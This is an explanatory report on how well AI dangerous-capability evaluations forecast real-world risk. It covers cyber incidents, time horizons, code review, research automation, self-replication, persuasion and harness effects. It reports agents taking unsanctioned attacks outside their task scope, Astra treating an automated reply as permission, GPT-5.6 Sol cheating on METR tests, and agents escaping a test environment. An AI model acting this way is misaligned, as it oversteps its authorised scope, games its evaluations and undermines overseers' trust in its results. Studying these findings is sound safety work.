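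This incident is better evidence of what the models would attempt than of what they could achieve. AISI cannot say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its analysis of their beliefs gave mixed results. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible unless the agents went beyond its scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with sound instructions, so the faults cannot fully explain what happened.

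On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, AISI published a study of cheating in its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The study indicated that models would look for forbidden shortcuts, but AISI did not anticipate that they would try to deceive people outside the test. The rates would also have been a poor guide to which model would do so, because Mythos Preview had the lowest rate but its successor, Mythos 5, took most of the unsanctioned actions.

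AISI then used the incident to design a new test, a simulation with no live targets. In 29.2% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack, which hides harmful code in software that others will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The attacks were outside the scope of the task, and Astra still occasionally carried them out after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits explicitly.

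Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. It says the main limitation of the result is that Astra may have recognised the simulation, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in deployment, even with its safeguards off.

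### Why the incidents do not give a success rate

A successful attack on a real organisation shows that a model can carry one out, but estimating how often models would succeed also requires knowing how many times they tried. The agents in Anthropic's tests broke into three real organisations. Their success rate would be 100% if they had reached only those three, but 0.1% if they had tried 3,000.

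The known incidents are also a selected group. A failed attempt may leave little trace, and an organisation that notices one may not know an AI agent was responsible. Successful attacks can go unnoticed as well. Anthropic found its three breaches only because OpenAI's announcement led it to look. The known incidents could therefore make attacks seem more or less successful than they are.

AISI's 122 runs provide a known total, but they measure how often a model attempted unsanctioned action, not how often it succeeded. Mythos 5 took such action in 21% of its runs. This rate is also hard to apply elsewhere because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack were not separate trials either, since they exchanged information and worked towards the same result.

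Most of the 2026 incidents involved unreleased models or models with their safeguards off. A customer using the released product would face refusals, classifiers and monitoring. But the agents in these tests were trying to solve an exercise, whereas a determined attacker could choose a more vulnerable victim, help the model when it got stuck, and try to conceal the attack. Anyone who lowers their estimate of the danger to allow for safeguards should also raise it to allow for a human attacker's help.

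An agent's chance of success also depends on how well the target is defended. If an agent can break into 2% of organisations and an attacker uses it against 100 chosen at random, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. The espionage campaign roughly fits this pattern, with many targets and a few successful intrusions. The same agent would have only a 2% chance against a single random organisation, and perhaps almost none against a well-defended bank. A government worried about whether attackers will find a victim somewhere needs to know the chance of at least one success, and the bank needs to know the chance against organisations with defences like its own, but the incidents so far don't provide either figure.

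## Do scores on software and research tasks predict real autonomous work?

An agent that attacks a network has a definite goal and can usually tell when it has reached it. A lot of other work isn't like that, including much of the research behind new AI systems. Evaluators still rely mainly on software and research tasks with definite goals to look for signs of two dangers. The first is that AI systems could take over AI development, which might then advance faster than people could check it. The second is that a system could act on its own for long periods, for example by copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control.

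Scores on software and research tasks have risen very fast. The same models have also sped up real work, but by much less than you would expect from the scores alone.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs rather than the time the model takes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

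If *t* is the human time, *h* the 50% horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve, then

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)**

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. An 80% chance requires (*t*/*h*)ᵇ to equal 0.25, and a 99% chance requires it to equal about 0.01. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, according to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. If *b* were 1, a value chosen here for simplicity, the model's 80% horizon would be 3 hours and its 99% horizon about 7 minutes. A model with a long 50% horizon can therefore still fail regularly on much shorter tasks, which matters a great deal if it has to work unattended. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

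A 50% success rate at a given task length is also an average, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length evidently makes a task hard for a model, so how long a real job takes people is only a rough guide to whether the model can do it.

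Anthropic reports that the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. The estimates depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and new testing software in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

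METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that task set, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by May 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's next update. It adds tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

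### How the tasks differ from ordinary work

METR designed the tasks in the earlier set to be self-contained and clearly specified, with results a program can check. This makes the test fair to both models and people, but METR acknowledges that the tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. Employees draw on past conversations and knowledge of the existing code, and they often have to meet other people's unwritten standards.

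The people METR hires to do its tasks aren't familiar with the project beforehand, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

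Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models complete far shorter tasks in the companies' real work than METR's chart suggests. He adds that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on the chart had implied. The companies and METR use different tasks and judge success differently, so some of the gap may come from the measurements. But evidence from real work deserves considerable weight, because the forecasts were about real work.

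Some dangerous uses of a model, however, aren't messy. Making training code run faster, for instance, has a clear measure of success, and a model can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. METR's tasks are probably a better guide to that kind of work than to running a whole research project.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model changes the code, and a program runs tests to check whether the problem is fixed. METR (2026) studied whether the people who maintain these projects would accept the changes. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

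The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the score from automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

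The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards, and others because the code failed to solve the problem or broke something else. All of these problems matter to a company that wants to save its engineers time. But someone using a model to write an attack tool needs the tool to work and has little reason to care about its style. The overall rejection rate therefore probably exaggerates how much automatic tests overstate dangerous capabilities.

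METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each had one attempt and couldn't respond to criticism, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. There was some sign that maintainers' acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was small and statistically insignificant among models that were the best available at their release.

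Code that people accept may still not save them any time. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR's follow-up suggested a speed-up, but many developers were no longer willing to work without AI, which made it hard to find a fair comparison group, and METR did not consider the estimate reliable.

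The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the models are so much better. The finding that developers mistakenly believed they were working faster will probably stay relevant for longer. Anthropic cites METR's research on this point as a reason to discount its own employees' estimates of how much AI helps them.

### When a model cheats on the test

Another weakness of automatic scoring is that a model can sometimes pass without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used code hidden in its early submissions to reveal information about the secret tests.

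The resulting time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

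None of these treatments shows whether the model could have done the tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as failures amounts to assuming that it couldn't, but it may have cheated because that was quicker. Failure seems the right score for predicting how useful a model will be as an employee, since the employer wouldn't get a working solution. But it may be too low for predicting what a model could do if it escaped human control, because such a model could use its ability to find and exploit flaws in the software around it.

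METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied little on the time-horizon test and based this judgement on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond other leading models.

Scoring mistakes can also make a model look less capable than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoring bug in one of METR's task sets that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

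### Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up and its research pace

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

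Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the number depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. Comparing scores is more informative. Mythos Preview did much better on this task than Opus 4, and far better than a person given a working day.

Other figures from inside Anthropic are smaller. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

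Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR then studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, with access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called this figure very uncertain.

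These results leave it unclear whether AI alone had doubled Anthropic's pace. If AI produced 80% of the extra progress, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, though the range around that estimate is wide. In July, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the later study as showing that the company had already crossed it. Both judgements could be right, since Anthropic's pace may have risen in between. Its published estimates went from at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 card to 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card. METR's estimate was higher partly because it included unreleased models.

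Outsiders can't fully check the study. Anthropic was entitled to remove confidential information from the public version, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The measure of pace comes from an index of tasks that are easy to verify, so METR's estimate, as reported by Infobae, could overstate real improvement for the same reason the task scores do. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger.

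### Why a real gain can have a small effect

A 52-fold gain on one task and a doubling of the overall pace can both be correct. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which holds that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, then

**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)**

If AI makes half of the work 52 times as fast, the whole goes 1.96 times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, the whole would go only twice as fast. If AI sped up 80% of the work by the same factor, the whole would go about 4.6 times as fast. These shares are invented, and research also depends on computing power and luck, but the calculation shows how an organisation can gain little from a very capable model.

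At Anthropic, models now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and employees generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. A modest change in the pace of research is therefore weak evidence that the models lack the abilities the tests measured.

One could use this reply to explain away almost any disappointing result. It would be more convincing with evidence that removing a particular bottleneck raises the pace. Anthropic has started using Claude to review proposed changes to its code. If human review was holding the company back, its research should speed up as Claude takes over more of the reviewing.

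Some of a company's bottlenecks are also safeguards, because people who review code can notice when something is wrong. An AI system acting on its own, or a reckless competitor, could skip that review. A small effect on a developer's own productivity therefore doesn't show that the model would have an equally small effect without review.

### Agents working on unpublished research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the agents worked largely alone, so organisational bottlenecks can't explain the results. The researchers gave the agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had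 six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional credit for renting processors. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work.

The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed human help only with logistics and one software bug. But both authors clearly rejected the resulting papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They said that the choice of data and experiments was poorly justified and that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

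The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small and unconvincing tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished having used less than half of their model credit. An AI reviewer the agents could consult accepted none of their drafts and raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, without changing their approach.

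Even specialists were poor at predicting which parts of the research the agents could do. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 of their collaborators before the experiment. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that would earn at least a weak acceptance.

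Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had done the work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the agents ignored the conference's nine-page limit, and the conference would have rejected both papers without review for that. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. METR's November update provides similar evidence. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

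Agents have done much better on an open research problem when they had a number to improve. Anthropic had Claude agents investigate whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

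It is harder to tell whether models are acquiring the judgement to choose their own direction. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, and had models suggest a next step. Another model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

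How much this weakness matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that most of it is incremental work of the kind Claude already does well, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. If so, a model with poor research judgement could still speed up AI development a lot. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Their results are good evidence against handing whole projects to mid-2026 models, but they don't show that models doing only the engineering would have little effect on the pace of development.

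### Loss of control and self-replication

Realistic tests provide even less support for the worry about systems acting on their own. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape human control, such as deception and self-preservation. Three of its authors independently rated each study's validity for each property it covered, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Of the 25 ratings for external validity, 24 were "proceed with caution", one was "insufficient", and none reached the top level, "reasonable".

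Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence. The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. They suspect some of the gaps can't be closed, because a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities would be dangerous. A low rating for external validity may therefore reflect limits on what researchers can responsibly test more than any weakness in the models.

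The review covers two studies of self-replication, which would require a system to copy its own weights to another computer and then adapt to its new surroundings. Black and colleagues (2025) tested many of the component skills separately and found that models fell short. Pan and colleagues (2025) tested fewer but more complete scenarios and reported positive results. The reviewers rated the evidence "speculative" because the results conflicted.

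Neither study tested whether a model could keep replicating without human help while acquiring resources, obtaining more computing power and avoiding detection. Even a model that passed every subtask might not be able to keep its copies running once a hosting company began shutting them down.

The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and its reassuring findings are especially likely to be out of date. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later escaped their test environment and coordinated on a large scale. This makes it harder to claim that current models can't take the early steps of an escape, but it doesn't show whether a model could get the money and computers to keep copies of itself running for months.

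## Do persuasion experiments predict influence outside the experiment?

Persuasion experiments can measure a real outcome, because researchers can let a model try to change someone's mind. Tests in biology and cyber security mostly have to use a substitute, since researchers can't, for example, let a model copy itself across the internet to see what happens. However, researchers pay the participants in persuasion experiments to talk to the model, and most people outside the experiment never start such a conversation.

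### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chat by text with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rate their agreement again. A randomly chosen control group chats with a model about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the groups. Some experiments instead record an act, such as giving money.

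A weaker method is to ask people how persuasive a message seems. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) criticises OpenAI for relying mainly on such judgements to assess its o1 model, because those judgements seldom match a message's actual effect.

Changes in opinion may also be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people in the UK to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But in the first experiment, which tested 15 combinations of model and instructions, how much a combination changed opinions was almost uncorrelated with how many signatures it won (a correlation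 of 0.05). With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5.

Other results from the petition experiments also suggest that opinions and actions respond to different things. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mostly among people who did. An experiment that measures only opinions could miss much of a model's value to a campaign that wants its supporters to act.

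### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Three of the experiments concerned British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

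| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points out of 100 | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The points measure shifts in average agreement, so an effect of 13 points does not mean that 13% of people changed sides. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person.

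The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This matters outside the experiment because some campaigns want short messages. According to Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, one vendor of AI campaign texting tells its bots to write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. A bot like that might be no more persuasive than a good volunteer, though it could talk to far more people.

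The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence is more certain (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The canvassers had to type and donations were limited to £1, so the result may not apply to doorstep conversations or larger gifts.

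### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people answered, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

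The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it covers a much longer period than earlier ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by many of the same people, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. One of the experiments by Chen and colleagues found a similar decline. A chatbot initially raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgements that did not fade over two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants and the two-week result was barely statistically significant.

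How much the decline matters depends on when the conversation takes place. A campaign that reaches someone the night before an election needs the effect to last only a day.

### Getting people to pay attention

People may not need much encouragement to continue a conversation once it has begun. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* could leave after two exchanges and still receive their full fee, but they stayed for seven on average. However, they came from a survey panel, and Chen and colleagues noticed that people from such a panel engaged more with a chatbot than people who came through an advertisement.

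Most people who are invited to have a conversation don't take part. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. A texting firm that Javaid interviewed reported sending 2.5 million texts and having 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a rate of about 1%. The firm also said 5% to 10% of people reply, so it may count only longer exchanges as conversations or text the same people several times.

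Estimates of the cost of persuading a voter depend heavily on how much of the effect remains outside the survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how the effect of a video advertisement in their experiments would compare with its effect on YouTube. The median answer was that 14% of the effect would remain, and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used 1% for advertisements but assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect. On those assumptions, a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and advertising costs $100. At the median of 14%, advertising would cost about $7. The finding that chatbots may be cheaper therefore depends mainly on the difference between the two assumptions.

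Chen and colleagues used older models, which typically wrote about 280 words in a whole conversation, less than the average single reply in the debater experiments. Their estimates may therefore understate how much a current model can persuade someone willing to read long messages. But a better model wouldn't necessarily get more people to reply.

### Disclosure and competing messages

Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive. Chen and colleagues randomly had their chatbot introduce itself as a person or as an AI and found no difference in persuasion, with enough precision to rule out a loss of more than about a fifth of the effect. But these participants had already agreed to take part, so the experiment did not measure how many people would delete an unexpected text from a bot that identified itself. Javaid reports that campaigns in California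 and North Dakota must identify a virtual assistant in the first message, which is when the recipient decides whether to answer.

Most experiments also present only one side. In an election, the other campaign can use its own ads, texts and chatbots, so some of the effects would cancel out. AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale, but Donald Trump's supporters by almost four before the 2024 US election. Americans may have been harder to move because they had already heard so much about both candidates, though the countries differ in many other ways.

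### The same effect with different numbers of people

Suppose there are 10 million voters, and a conversation raises support for a candidate by five percentage points among those who have one. The effect on the whole electorate is

**share who take part × effect per conversation**

This is a simple case of reweighting by type of use, with no effect on people who don't take part. The five points roughly match what Chen and colleagues found after five weeks, but the shares are illustrative.

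| Share who take part | Conversations | Additional supporters | Change in total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 90,000 | 4,500 | 0.045 points |
| 15% | 1.5 million | 75,000 | 0.75 points |
| 50% | 5 million | 250,000 | 2.5 points |

The experimental result is the same in all three rows, but the effect on the electorate is more than 50 times as large in the last row as in the first. Doubling the model's persuasiveness in the first row would add only another 4,500 supporters. Tappin (2025) makes the same argument about digital content generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones.

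The formula assumes that the effect per conversation stays the same as more people take part. That effect could fall if the first participants are unusually curious or undecided, or rise if they are mostly committed supporters who can't become much more supportive.

### Evidence from real elections

The clearest case of an AI persuader in a real election comes from Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court race. A group supporting the liberal candidate used a chatbot to text more than 1.1 million people the group had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The candidate won easily, but the published account mentions no comparison group, so we can't tell from her victory whether the chatbot had any effect.

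Rough figures suggest the conversations had little influence on the outcome. If each of 10,000 conversations had raised the chance of supporting her by five percentage points, she would have gained about 500 supporters. Simply sending the texts may have mattered more. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* reports that ordinary text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 US midterms. The same effect on 1.1 million people would bring out about 2,750 more voters, though some might not vote for the sender's candidate.

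Around the November 2024 election, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned California voters to use either a chatbot called BallotBot or an ordinary digital voter guide. Compared with the guide, BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions about the ballot measures but had no clear effect on their reported turnout or vote choices. BallotBot was designed to inform people, so a chatbot designed to persuade them might still affect whether or how they vote.

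Evidence on covert influence operations is weaker still. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that such operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations with members of the public. These reports make the threat model more realistic, but they don't show that the conversations change anyone's mind.

### Do experiments overstate or understate influence?

One argument that persuasion experiments overstate influence outside the experiment is that most people pay little attention to politics. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI mostly to reinforce what people already read and do, and think lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments AFP described, estimates that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage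 point. It also suggests that AI may operate on a different scale, but it compares advertising with experiments in which every participant has a conversation with the AI.

Persuasion experiments may understate chatbots' influence outside the experiment, because many people now start these conversations themselves. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10% to 15% of Americans report using chatbots to learn about elections. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which he also uses for meal planning and job hunting. An experiment with one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can't measure the effect of one that someone consults every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations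 accumulate.

A chatbot can also affect voting without trying to persuade anyone. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a study of seven popular chatbots in which 5.9% of answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. The study did not measure whether these errors stopped anyone from voting, but persuasion experiments would miss this kind of influence.

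Experiments very probably overstate the effect of a campaign that sends unsolicited messages, because about 99% of recipients never have the conversation. It is less clear whether they overstate the effect of a widely used chatbot whose developer, deliberately or not, gives it a political slant. It would already have the audience that campaigns struggle to reach, but each conversation would probably have a smaller effect if the chatbot were not openly arguing for one side. For a fraudster trying to deceive one person, or a model trying to win over the employee who checks its work, the effect on that person matters far more than reach. Experiments on policy opinions and £1 donations give little idea of how large that effect would be when the person has much more to lose.

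## How much does a result depend on the set-up that was tested?

An AI model was more persuasive than coached debaters, but the same model lost that lead when it was limited to human length and speed. The results of dangerous-capability tests also depend on choices like this. Evaluators test a whole system, although reports usually attribute the score to the model. The system consists of one checkpoint (a saved version of the model), a harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions), a computing budget, and safeguards that are either on or off. Any of these can differ in deployment.

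| Part of the set-up | How deployment may differ | As a forecast, the test result is |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The developer trains the model further before release | Too low or too high |
| Harness and tools | Products and attackers use better tools or memory | Usually too low |
| Computing budget | Attackers may spend more, and ordinary users less | Too low for the attackers, too high for the users |
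| Safeguards off | Customers face refusals and classifiers | Too high for most customers |
| Safeguards on | Attackers get round them or remove them | Too low for those attackers |

An elicitation gap is the shortfall between what evaluators got a model to do and what it could do in a better set-up. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers underestimate their models because they elicit too little, and that they don't publish enough for outsiders to tell how large the gap is.

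### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. It gives an unusually clear measurement of how much a harness can affect a score, although it does not test a dangerous capability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both from the same day in September 2026.

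With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is about as large when the effort is the same. Extra reasoning generally helped with the Standard harness and made almost no difference with the other. The model mostly needed a better memory, but someone who had seen only the Standard results might have concluded that it needed more reasoning. Spending doesn't explain the gap either, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

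OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings, so the lower score understated how well those products could do on these games.

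ARC Prize now reports results with both harnesses, using the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. For a dangerous capability, the Provider Adapter result is usually more important, since an attacker will use whatever works.

Using different harnesses can badly distort a comparison between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, still a very large improvement. These figures don't show how large the gap would be on a cyber or biology test.

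### How much computing the model may use

The best evidence on token budgets and dangerous capabilities comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The team, mainly from AISI, measured how scores rose as models used more tokens on two cyber tests and five tests in other fields.

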